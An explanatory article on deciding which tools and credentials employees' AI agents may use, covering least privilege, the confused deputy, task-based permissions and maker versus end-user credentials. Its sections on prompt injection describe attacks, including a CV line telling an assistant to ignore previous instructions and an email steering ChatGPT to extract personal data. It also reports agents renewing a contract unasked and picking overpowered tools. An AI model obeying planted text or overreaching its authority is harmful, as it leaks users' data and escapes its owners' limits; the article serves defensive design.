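# Deciding which employees' AI agents may use which tools

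## What does it mean to give an employee's AI agent a tool?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, at an employee's request or on a schedule. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as searching the company's files, browsing the web, sending an email or editing a customer record. Many companies now give agents to their staff, and someone, usually an IT administrator, has to decide whose agent gets which tools. This is a form of access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for security chiefs, distinguishes agents from the employees and conventional software that access control has long dealt with. Employees can stop and ask when a task falls outside their role, and conventional software follows steps its developers set, but an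 agent works out its own steps as it goes, at the speed of software.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic mechanism as a model calling tools in a loop on a person's behalf. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something, for instance by writing a file or sending an email. The distinction is useful but imperfect, because even a web search, which is a retrieval tool, sends the search terms outside the company.

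Tools usually come packaged in a connector, which links an assistant to another system, such as Google Drive or Outlook, and offers one or more tools. Vendors use different names for connectors. In ChatGPT, they are called "apps", and a "plugin" may bundle several apps with written instructions for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*.

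At a hypothetical company, Dana works in HR, Eli works in sales, and each has an AI agent. Dana handles salaries and redundancies, so the administrator hasn't let Dana's agent access the live web or send messages outside the company. Eli looks up prospective customers and writes to them, so Eli's agent can do both. Dana and Eli can both read a shared folder containing a plan to reorganise the company.

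### One request, from question to answer

Dana asks the agent how many sales posts the reorganisation plan would cut. The assistant's software passes the question to the model, along with a list of the available tools that gives each tool's name, description and inputs. The model produces a short structured message that names the file search tool and supplies the search terms. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own"; other software reads the message and carries out the search.

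To do so, that software must present a credential to the file store. A credential is a piece of data, often a temporary token, that proves whose authority a request is made under. Here the credential is Dana's own, but some shared agents use maker credentials, which belong to the person who built the agent, regardless of who is using it. The file store checks what the credential gives access to and either returns the matching passages or refuses the request. The model doesn't need to receive the credential, and OpenAI recommends keeping credentials out of the model's context.

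The context is everything the model reads before it produces its next output: the standing instructions, the conversation so far, and now several paragraphs of the reorganisation plan. The model can then call another tool, which repeats the cycle, or write the answer. If Dana had asked the agent to email the figure to a colleague, the cycle would have ended with the model calling an email tool, which would have sent the message.

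Taking a tool away from a model restricts what it can do. A model with no email tool, for example, can draft a message but cannot send it. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets the server behind a connector change its list of tools depending on the credential it receives. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also requires the server to implement access controls, so the server must check incoming calls even if it has left a tool off the list. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call.

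Some tools give the company fewer chances to intervene. Anthropic runs its web search tool on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several searches before the customer's software receives a response. An employer that wanted to inspect each search term before it was sent could not do so in its own code, so it would have to use a different search tool or go without one.

### Four questions inside one grant

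"Give Eli's agent email" sounds like one decision, but it contains four:

1. Who may use the tool?
2. Which of its actions has the administrator switched on?
3. What does the source system let the credential reach?
4. Who sees the output?

On ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, administrators decide separately which roles may use an app and, where the app supports it, which read and write actions it may perform. Another setting determines when ChatGPT must ask the employee before acting. Permission for one thing does not imply permission for another. OpenAI explains, for example, that an employee can have a plugin installed and still be unable to use an app inside it. A connector that can only read today may gain a write action in its next update, so OpenAI advises companies to hold back new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

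The third question concerns source-system permissions, which are the rights to a file, channel or record set in the system that stores it rather than in the assistant. Access to an app in ChatGPT does not override them, according to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*. If the file store bars Eli from the salary records, an agent using Eli's credential cannot read them either, however many tools it has. But the file store only checks whether the agent may read the text, and does not control what the agent does with it afterward.

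The text an agent retrieves can reach its whole audience, meaning everyone who will see the agent's output, not only the person who asked. Dana may read the answer alone, but if her agent posts it in a channel with forty members, all forty are the audience, and the file store has checked only Dana's rights. Requiring approval before the agent sends something helps only with that step. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises sensitive customer files and drafts replies. A human can stop a bad reply, but the agent has already read the files, and their contents could still get out by any other route the agent is permitted to use.

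### How a stranger's text can steer an agent

An agent can act against its user's wishes even when the user has done nothing wrong. The usual cause is prompt injection, in which a model treats text that a third party has put in a document, email or web page as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likens this to phishing. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's assistant to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. Unlike a database, which can keep commands and data apart, a language model receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, so the recruiter's request and the applicant's hidden line reach it as the same kind of input.

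OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025, and that would have looked plausible in Dana's inbox. It opened with pleasantries about "restructuring materials", then claimed that the reader's assistant was fully authorised to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the user asked only for research into the day's emails about a new employee process, and the attack worked half the time.

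Models have since become much harder to fool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent against the earlier Opus 4.8. But complete products still fail. On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed three security flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an email the victim never opened could make the assistant leak confidential data. Microsoft has patched all three flaws, and Cato knows of no customers affected. Good test results don't rule out such failures, because a test covers a fixed number of scenarios, while a company's agents read whatever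 anyone sends them, inside a product with many parts besides the model.

Security engineers would normally deal with this by drawing a trust boundary, a line inside or around an organisation that data or authority should cross only under a rule. One boundary separates the company from the outside world, and another might separate HR from everyone else. Lecturers at UT Austin draw one between an untrusted source, such as an email or web page, and a dangerous tool, such as a network connection. The boundary has to be there, outside the model, because nothing in the model's context enforces it.

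### Why a written prohibition is not an access control

Suppose the administrator leaves Eli's agent with all its tools and adds a standing instruction never to send HR material outside the company. This will probably work most days. But the instruction is more text in the model's context, alongside the web pages and emails the agent reads, and the model isn't certain to follow it every time.

Christodorescu and colleagues consider a model that guards a resource and correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests. An attacker will look for the remaining 1 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and a message that fails once may fail every time, but attackers can vary the wording and build on whatever comes close. A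 99 per cent success rate is therefore poor for access control, though it would be fine for a spam filter.

A mail server can be set to reject any request that carries the agent's credential and is addressed outside the company. It rejects the request whatever the model has read. This is an access control, a check that runs outside the model, at the system where the effect would occur. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and illustrates the alternative with a coding agent sent to fix a bug. The code contains planted text directing the agent to switch off a security test. The agent may well try, but the code repository's rules block the change before it reaches a live system.

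David C reaches a similar position by treating the model as an "inherently confusable" version of the confused deputy, a program that someone without authority gets to use its own authority for them. On that view, a designer should assume that an attacker may one day control any tool the model can call, and ask how bad that would be.

An agent can also overstep without an attacker. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. Even if the supplier is approved and the sum is within the limit, nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. A company could add a sentence about renewals to the instructions, but the instructions could still omit other cases. Requiring approval for new commitments would catch this case and others that nobody had listed.

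Instructions are still useful because they reduce the number of bad attempts that the hard controls have to stop. Hard controls are also blunt. A mail server can check the address on a message, but it cannot readily tell that the third paragraph paraphrases the reorganisation plan. More generally, Christodorescu and colleagues say that rules about clicks and keystrokes break easily, but there may be no way to enforce rules about what an agent is really doing.

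### Tools go to people, and people share files

Administrators usually grant tools to people, one by one or by role, but people with different tools can have access to the same file. The administrator withheld web access and outside sending from Dana's agent to protect the material Dana works with, which includes the reorganisation plan. Eli's agent can read the same plan, and it also reads web pages written by strangers and can send messages out.

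For Eli's agent, the answers to the first three questions all look fine. Eli's role includes the tools, the administrator has switched on the actions, and the file store allows Eli to access the folder. The agent also seems to satisfy least privilege, the principle that every program and user should hold only the permissions its job needs, because selling requires the web and email. OpenAI advises companies to review capabilities together as well as individually, because an agent that can both access sensitive data and send information outside the company could disclose that data. But nobody decided on this combination. One person gave the sales team its tools, another shared a folder, and neither had reason to think about the other's choice.

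Each of the obvious fixes has a drawback. If Eli's agent can't send anything outside the company, it is not much use for sales. Removing Eli from the folder protects this plan but not the next document that HR shares with sales. The company could extend Dana's restrictions to everyone who can read anything from HR, but in most offices that would leave very few agents with access to the web.

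## What does least privilege require of an AI agent?

Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), as one of eight design principles for computers that many people share. They wrote that each program and user should have only the privileges "necessary to complete the job", for three reasons: an accident or error does less damage, privileged programs have fewer chances to interact in unintended ways, and anyone investigating the misuse of a privilege has fewer programs to check.

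Least privilege limits access to what a job requires, and an agent's job can be narrower than its user's. Eli's agent seemed to satisfy the principle because Eli's job is selling, which requires the web and email. But the agent's job on a given morning might be to write to one prospect, and it doesn't need a reorganisation plan for that. Whether the agent has too much access depends on whether the company measures against the person's job or the agent's task, and much of the disagreement about agent permissions is about which to use.

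### Three principles that go with it

Under fail-safe defaults, another of the eight principles, access is off unless somebody has granted it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to give Dana's agent a tool that Dana needs, Dana will complain the same day. If the company instead lists what agents may not do and leaves something out, nobody complains, because everything works. OpenAI's advice follows the same principle, recommending that a connector's new actions be held back until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

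Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. For an agent, this means one approval at the start of a session can't cover everything that follows. Even checking every tool call doesn't remove what the agent has already read from its context. If HR removes Eli from the shared folder at noon, the file store will refuse the next request, but if Eli's agent read the plan at eleven, it still has the text.

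Separation of privilege requires two keys for one lock. The equivalent for an agent is a human who must approve certain actions, which helps only to the extent that the human reviews each request carefully. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but someone who approves nearly every request probably isn't reading them all closely. The approver also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent writes the explanation that the approver reads, planted text can shape both the request and the case for it, so Parkinson and colleagues propose that the permission system write the explanation from its own records.

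### The compiler and the billing file

A program can misuse a privilege that it was given for good reason. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about this from around 1977, when Hardy worked with Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. To learn which features of the programming language people used, the company also had the compiler write statistics to a file called STAT in the same directory, so staff gave the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX.

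SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence for that directory, the operating system let it open BILL, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever another one appeared. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to state whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two authorities.

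The compiler acted on authority from two parties and had no way to keep the two separate. Hardy's solution is a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and a customer who wanted debugging output would supply another for the chosen file. A customer with no right to write to BILL could not supply a capability for writing to it.

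Least privilege alone would have protected the billing records, since the compiler needed to write to only one file but had permission to write to the whole directory. The confusion would have remained, because a customer could still have named STAT as the output file and made the compiler overwrite its own statistics.

An AI agent is in the compiler's position whenever it works for an employee on text that somebody else wrote. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment goes through on a valid credential. The payment service can verify the caller's identity,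 but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

In a capability-style design, Dana would attach the reorganisation plan to a request, and the agent would receive only that file, not a general right to search everything Dana can open. Planted text might still make the agent misuse the plan, but it could not make the agent search salary records. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework in the work they reviewed that applies this design from end to end.

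### Five levels at which to narrow an agent

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a company can apply least privilege to an agent. At the invented company they might work like this:

| Level | What the company decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | Dana's agent has no tool for the live web or for outside email. |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | Eli asks for a summary of some call notes. The agent has an email tool, but the system won't run it during this task. |
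| Argument | Which inputs the tool will accept | Eli asks the agent to write to a prospect. It can send only to the address in that prospect's customer record. |
| Data | How much the tool returns to the model | Dana asks how many sales posts the plan would cut. The tool returns the number and leaves out names and salaries. |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | Dana's agent starts a second agent to draw an organisation chart. The second agent gets the job titles and no access to HR's files. |

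The first level is the easiest to set up. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority, and there is evidence that models use authority they don't need even when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 tasks with six tools for each. All six could do the job, but three had more power than it needed. The three ordinary tools could fail with temporary errors, such as a dropped connection. Six of the eleven models tested picked an overpowered tool in more than 30 per cent of tasks before they had tried all the ordinary ones. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 did it 5 times before trying any ordinary tool, 13 times after trying one and 35 times after trying two. The three most careful models, including GPT-5.2, stayed below 10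 per cent overall, and newer models may do better still, but withholding a tool prevents its misuse whichever model the agent runs on.

Many systems stop at the first level. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. All three controlled which tools a model could see, but none checked the arguments of a call by default. This is a large omission for a tool like email, where nearly all the risk lies in who receives the message and what it contains. Delegation adds another difficulty because a sub-agent may hand part of its work to another sub-agent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats every link in that chain as a possible target for attackers. Surapani and colleagues propose that no link may pass on more authority than it received.

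Even if a company gets all five levels right, an agent can still learn too much. Suppose Eli has no access to the reorganisation plan, but his agent can see that HR has booked a week of private meetings with the sales team and that the company has withdrawn its sales job adverts. Eli is entitled to know each fact, but the agent can infer the plan by combining them. Surapani and colleagues call this aggregation, and found no existing mechanism that limits what information an agent may combine over a whole task.

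### Roles or tasks?

Role-based access control (RBAC) grants permissions to roles, such as "sales", and assigns people to those roles. An administrator can list the roles, ask each department head to confirm them, and show an auditor a year later what each role allowed. But a role has to cover everything its holders do, so it grants more access than any one task needs. Unused permissions also tend to accumulate. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud systems used only 1 per cent of the permissions they held.

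Permissions written for a single task can be much tighter. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a user who tells an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. But nobody knows this until the user makes the request, so a person or a program has to work out the permissions then.

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) automate that step. OAuth is the standard websites use to let an app act for a user, and its permissions usually cover kinds of action, such as making transfers. If a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the permission that allows this would also let a hijacked agent send a different amount to someone else. Finer categories don't solve this, because the right amount may depend on something the agent hasn't looked up yet.

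In a system called PAuth, the user signs the text of the task, and each service involved uses its own language model to translate that text into the calls the task should produce. Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi card balance from a Chase account. Chase's server allows a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance, and Citi's server signs the balance it reports so that the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $1,200, a $300 payment goes through, but a $301 payment needs the user's approval first. In tests, PAuth let through all 100 legitimate tasks and stopped all 634 calls that departed from the user's request.

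These are very good results, but Sharma and colleagues assume that the task is unambiguous and that the user reads it carefully before signing. PAuth also can't predict a value that a model has to find by reading, such as an email address in a document, so the user has to confirm it. Eli's agent spends much of its day reading documents for such details, so Eli would see a lot of confirmation requests.

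A task-based system also gives attackers a new target. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt could produce wider permissions than the user intended. PAuth and *ToolFence* (2026) both guard against this by keeping outside text away from the model that works out the permissions. In ToolFence, that model receives only the user's request and tool descriptions that the system controls. This blocks the main route of attack, but Eli could reopen it by pasting a prospect's email into the request.

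Tasks also change partway through. If the GitLab user now asks for a summary of the same issue, the safe course is to clear the agent's context and work out its permissions again, but the agent then loses everything it has learned. Keeping the context means changing the permissions while the context may contain a stranger's text. Progent, a system described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, lets a model propose new rules but uses a logic solver to detect any that would widen the agent's permissions, and those need approval.

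Microsoft took a middle position in advice it published on 16 July 2026. It tells companies to keep roles but design them around "discrete tasks, not teams or org charts", such as "Summarize labeled documents" or "Create a draft ticket". An agent that needs more access for a particular task gets it for a limited time, then returns to its basic role. Eli's company might replace one sales role with three: researching a prospect, drafting a message, and sending to an address already in the customer database. Microsoft also warns, much as OpenAI does, that several reasonable roles can add up to a dangerous one. An agent that held all three of Eli's roles at once, with access to the shared folder, would pose the same risk as it did with the single sales role.

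A company has good reason to keep roles as an outer limit even if it adopts task-based permissions. Surapani and colleagues consider roles too coarse for decisions about single calls but suitable for broad entitlements. Sharma and colleagues don't present PAuth as a replacement for company-wide limits either. A spending cap of $500 doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked for $100, and a company needs both checks. The plainest reason to keep the outer limit is that a task-based permission doesn't protect the company when the task itself is harmful. If Eli asks the agent to send the reorganisation plan to a friend at a competitor, a perfect translation of the request would authorise the agent to send it.

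Role and task limits can be combined so that the task only removes permissions. If R is the set of calls the role allows and T is the set the task appears to need, the agent may make only the calls that are in both, R ∩ T. An attacker who corrupts the estimate of T can at worst make it include every call, which leaves the agent with R. The role therefore has to be safe enough on its own. Eli's role isn't, because it allows the agent to read HR's plan and to write to strangers.

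### Permissions that stretch and shrink during a task

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which adjusts an agent's permissions while it works. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. It can gain others for a limited time, within an outer boundary set by its owner, and can give them up early. The security team also sets a ceiling that forbids certain combinations of permissions.

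Borrowing permissions uses up a budget that refills over time. The budget drains faster when the permissions are more powerful and when the session is closer to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, permission to read has a weight of 1, permission to write 3 and permission to administer 9. The ceiling forbids any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for changing or sending things outside. The amount deducted per minute is the total weight of the borrowed permissions multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of those three that the session has had so far, counting the new request. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two. The system refuses any request that would complete the set, however much budget remains. Repeated requests increase the deduction further.

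Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in a public code repository. It has already read comments from the public, which count as untrusted input, so permission to read the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units of its budget a minute. Write access would add an outside channel, and the two permissions together would use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes, borrows write access for another six at a slightly higher rate, and then returns both permissions, it uses 93 units. Requesting both for twenty minutes at the start would have used 240. In a second example, the agent reads planted instructions to collect private code and publish it. It borrows read access to eight private repositories before it runs short of budget, but the ceiling blocks both of its attempts to publish.

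The proposal is untested. Both examples come from a short simulation, with numbers Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the mechanism visible. They also derive a bound that holds however the model behaves. Extra authority, measured as weight multiplied by time, cannot exceed the starting budget plus refills and any top-ups the owner grants. The bound assumes that every route by which the agent can act passes through the system that issues permissions, which would be hard to arrange in a company with dozens of connectors. Limiting how long an agent holds a permission also may not stop it from leaking a document, which takes only seconds.

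For Eli's agent, the ceiling matters more than the budget. Once the agent had read a web page and the reorganisation plan in the same session, it could no longer send anything outside. That would protect the plan, but it would also block Eli's main use for the agent, which is to read a prospect's website and a confidential customer record and then write to the prospect. Parkinson and colleagues accept that such work would need an approved exception, or a trusted step that passes a cleaned-up version of the material to a separate session.

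The proposal also relies on agents choosing lower-cost permissions when they can see the costs. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this on eight models with the ToolPrivBench tasks. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager after a reorganisation. Three of its tools go through the normal HR process, and three bypass it, for instance by writing directly to the employee database. The researchers labelled each tool's description with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10.

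The labels helped, but often they only delayed the use of overpowered tools. They cut the share of tasks in which Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models, used such a tool too early from 38.4 to 19.1 per cent. Yet the share in which it used one at any point fell only from 77.2 to 73.0 per cent, because it tried the ordinary tools first, got a temporary error from each, and then used an overpowered one anyway. Combining the labels with an instruction to prefer low privilege and retry ordinary tools worked better, raising the share of tasks it completed without an overpowered tool from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent. For five of the eight models, though, that share stayed below a third in every condition. Labels are easy to add and worth having, but a company can't rely on them to stop an agent from using tools it shouldn't. The experiment did not include an enforced budget, the part of the elastic proposal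 that would work even if the model didn't follow instructions.

### When nobody knows the steps in advance

People give work to agents partly to avoid planning every step, so it may seem impossible to grant the minimum beforehand.

But setting a limit doesn't require predicting the agent's steps. Dana can say that the agent won't need to email anyone outside the company to count the sales posts, even without knowing which files it will open. Tymshare didn't know which file a customer would name either, but Hardy's capabilities would have let the customer supply the permission along with the request.

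The objection has more force for open-ended work. If Eli asks why renewals fell last quarter, the answer might be in the customer database, the support tickets or a colleague's notes, and a tight estimate of what the agent needs will often be wrong. Wrong refusals waste time, and they encourage people to approve requests unread or grant broad access to stop the requests. A refusal may also prompt the agent to try a more powerful tool, as temporary faults did in ToolPrivBench, which didn't test refusals. Surapani and colleagues therefore want tests of permission systems to count wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks they stop. Saltzer and Schroeder didn't regard their principles as absolute rules, but treated a violation as a warning that the design needed a careful review.

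A practical compromise is to give agents more freedom where mistakes do little harm. Surapani and colleagues suggest narrow credentials and logging for low-risk reading, an automatic check at the tool's server for medium-risk actions, and human approval for each outside message, payment or deletion. This suits Eli's question about renewals, which requires the agent to read a lot but send nothing. It works less well for prospecting, because Eli's agent sends outside messages all day and Eli would soon stop reading the approval requests.

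For that work it makes more sense to limit what the agent can read. An agent that writes to prospects doesn't need the HR folder, so the company could block the agent from opening it even though Eli can. But the file store will let the agent in if it uses Eli's credential, so the company would have to give the agent a credential with less access than Eli's or put another check in front of the file store.

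## Whose permissions does an agent use when it calls a tool?

The choice of credential matters most when several people share one agent, because the file store goes by the credential, whoever typed the question.

Suppose Dana builds an agent that answers questions about holidays and parental leave, and shares it with the whole company. The answers are in a policy folder that everyone can read. Dana can also read the reorganisation plan and the salary records. Eli can read the plan but not the salaries, and a new intern can read neither. They all use the same agent, with the same instructions and the same file search tool.

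### One agent, three credentials

With end-user credentials, the agent acts with the permissions of whoever is using it. When the intern first asks something that requires the file store, the agent shows a sign-in prompt or uses a session the intern already has open. The sign-in service issues a token for the intern, and the agent's software attaches it to the search request. The file store then returns only what the intern may read, so the agent finds nothing when the intern asks about salaries. Microsoft says Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, is meant to work this way, so an agent can't do something for users who lack permission to do it themselves.

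With maker credentials, Dana signs in once, while building the agent, and the platform keeps that connection. When the intern asks a question weeks later, the platform sends the search with Dana's permissions. The file store treats it as a valid request from someone in HR and returns whatever matches, including salary records. Dana may have instructed the agent to discuss only leave, but a written prohibition doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply.

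The third option is an agent identity, an account that belongs to the agent and has a named owner. An administrator creates the account and lets it read the policy folder. When the intern asks a question, the agent's software proves the agent's identity to the sign-in service, for instance with a certificate, and receives a token for the agent. The file store then checks only the agent's permissions. Microsoft is previewing this for Dataverse, its business database, where an agent gets its own user account and an administrator assigns it security roles.

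| Credential | What Dana can get | What Eli can get | What the intern can get | Who appears in the file store's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-user | Policies, plan, salaries | Policies, plan | Policies | The person asking, and the agent too if the token identifies both |
| Maker (Dana's) | Policies, plan, salaries | Policies, plan, salaries | Policies, plan, salaries | Dana |
| Agent identity, limited to the policy folder | Policies | Policies | Policies | The agent |

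The agent identity is safe here only because its account has so little access. If the administrator let the agent read everything in HR, the intern could get the salary records again, this time under the agent's name.

Maker credentials also produce a misleading log. If the intern gets the salary records through the agent, the file store's log shows that Dana opened them. To find the intern, an investigator would have to match that entry with the agent platform's records. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists the contents of exportable logs for shared agents in ChatGPT, including the start and end of each run, each connector call, and how the connector's sign-in was resolved. An agent identity keeps Dana's name out of the file store's log, but the investigator still needs the platform's records to learn who asked.

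### Tokens that identify both the person and the agent

End-user credentials can leave a misleading log too. If an agent presents the intern's token, the file store can't distinguish the agent's requests from the intern's own. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, calls this impersonation and reports that it is common. If forty files disappear, the log won't show whether the intern deleted them or the agent did after misreading a request.

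Impersonation can also cause mistakes while the agent is working. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, imagine an agent that logs in to a patient portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and supplies the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the text and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had identified the agent as text-only, it could have asked for a human to review the video.

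The alternative is delegation, in which the token identifies both parties. One field, usually called "sub" for subject, identifies the person who granted the authority. Another, often called "act" for actor, identifies the agent using it. A file store that receives such a token can apply Eli's permissions and any further limits on the agent, and log both identities. Systems don't yet do this consistently, and a receiving system may have to infer the agent's identity from how the agent's software was registered. To address this, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard, would define what each field means.

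An agent usually gets a delegated token by exchanging another token for it. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, the internet standard for such exchanges, cover impersonation as well as delegation, so a vendor's support for token exchange doesn't guarantee that the agent will appear in the log. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* sets out a delegated exchange in Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service. For an agent that looks up one of Eli's customers, it would go like this:

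1. Eli signs in to a chat application and receives a token addressed to the agent's blueprint, the template from which the company creates agents of this kind.
2. The application passes Eli's token to the blueprint.
3. The blueprint proves its own identity to Entra and receives a second token, which identifies the particular agent working for Eli.
4. The agent presents both tokens and asks for access to the customer database.
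5. Entra checks that Eli's token is addressed to this blueprint and that the second token belongs to this agent. It then issues a third token, which works only for the customer database.

The agent never sends Eli's original token to the database. If someone sends the blueprint a token addressed to a different service, Entra rejects the exchange. Someone who stole the third token could use it only on the customer database, and only until it expired.

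The agent in this exchange can't show Eli a consent screen, so an administrator has to approve its permissions in advance. It can then do only things that Eli is allowed to do and the administrator has approved. This is one way to give an agent less access than its user, but it may not be precise enough to protect the reorganisation plan. OAuth permissions tend to be broad, so an administrator who lets Eli's agent read any files is probably letting it read every file that Eli can.

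Delegation can also exempt an agent from rules that an administrator writes for agents. Entra's Conditional Access feature decides whether to issue a token based on conditions such as location or the state of a device. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, a rule aimed at agent identities doesn't apply when an agent acts on a user's behalf, because the user is the subject of the token. A rule that stopped agents from connecting from abroad wouldn't stop Eli's agent, so the administrator would also need a rule that applied to Eli.

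If Eli's agent passes part of its work to a second agent, the second agent should get a narrower token. South compares two ways to do this. The first agent can ask a central server for the narrower token, which keeps control in one place and makes access easier to withdraw, but adds a delay. Or it can use a token format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting anyone. This is faster, but if Eli later withdraws the first agent's access, he can't immediately cancel copies it has already passed on. South suggests limiting the number of operations a token allows, so that a token good for five reads can expose only five reads' worth of data, even if the cancellation arrives late.

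### How one builder's access reaches everyone

In February 2026, Microsoft published a list of ten mistakes it repeatedly finds in companies' agents. The sixth is "author authentication", another name for maker credentials. Every user of such an agent inherits the maker's permissions, so people can read data and perform operations that their own accounts would not allow. This also undermines separation of duties, which means splitting a sensitive process between people so that nobody can complete it alone. If the intern prepares a payment and Dana has to approve it, an agent running as Dana might let the intern do both.

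Tymshare's compiler had the same flaw, but it was harder to exploit because the customer first had to learn the billing file's name. The intern only has to ask a question, and the search tool will find the file.

Several other mistakes on Microsoft's list make this one worse. If the maker shares the agent with the whole organisation, everyone in it gets the maker's access. If the maker also turns off authentication, anyone with the link gets that access too. If an email tool lets the model choose the recipient, an attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent send out the maker's files. An agent that nobody has used for months still responds when called, and if its owner has left the company, nobody is responsible for noticing the call.

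Microsoft illustrates the list with a help desk agent. Someone on the support team connects it to a company database so it can look up customer information, then decides it doesn't need authentication because only colleagues will use it. No alert goes off and nobody reviews it. By Microsoft's count, this simple agent has more than half of the ten problems.

People who make these choices often have a sensible reason. Duffy (2026), writing on a Microsoft support forum, had read-only access to ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests, and wanted colleagues to get answers from it through an agent. A coworker pointed out the setting for maker-provided credentials, and it worked. This may well have been harmless if the colleagues were entitled to the information. But if an agent's maker can read every salary in the company, the same setting could let anyone who uses the agent read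 them too.

Microsoft recommends using the author's credentials for low-risk tools and for services that everyone may use. Its examples are looking up the support team's phone number for a postal code and fetching a weather forecast. For data that only some people may see, it recommends having users sign in. Dana's agent falls between these cases because the leave policies are open to everyone, but the credential that fetches them also gives access to the salary records.

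### What the default is, and how to change it

Microsoft's February post appears to contradict itself about which credentials are the default. It says makers may use their own credentials because this is the default for "certain tools", but a few lines later it says the default in Copilot Studio is end-user credentials.

For most tools, the second statement is right. In Microsoft's documentation, end-user credentials are the default for connectors and for flows, which are automated sequences of steps. A maker who switches to maker-provided credentials gets a warning before publishing the agent. Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors (preview) in Copilot Studio*, written when the feature was in preview, gives the same default for connectors, so the safer default isn't new. The February post doesn't identify the tools that work differently, so a company has to check the setting on each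 tool, especially anything other than an ordinary connector or flow.

A new connector starts with the safer setting, but unless an administrator intervenes, any maker can switch it to the other kind of credential and ignore the warning.

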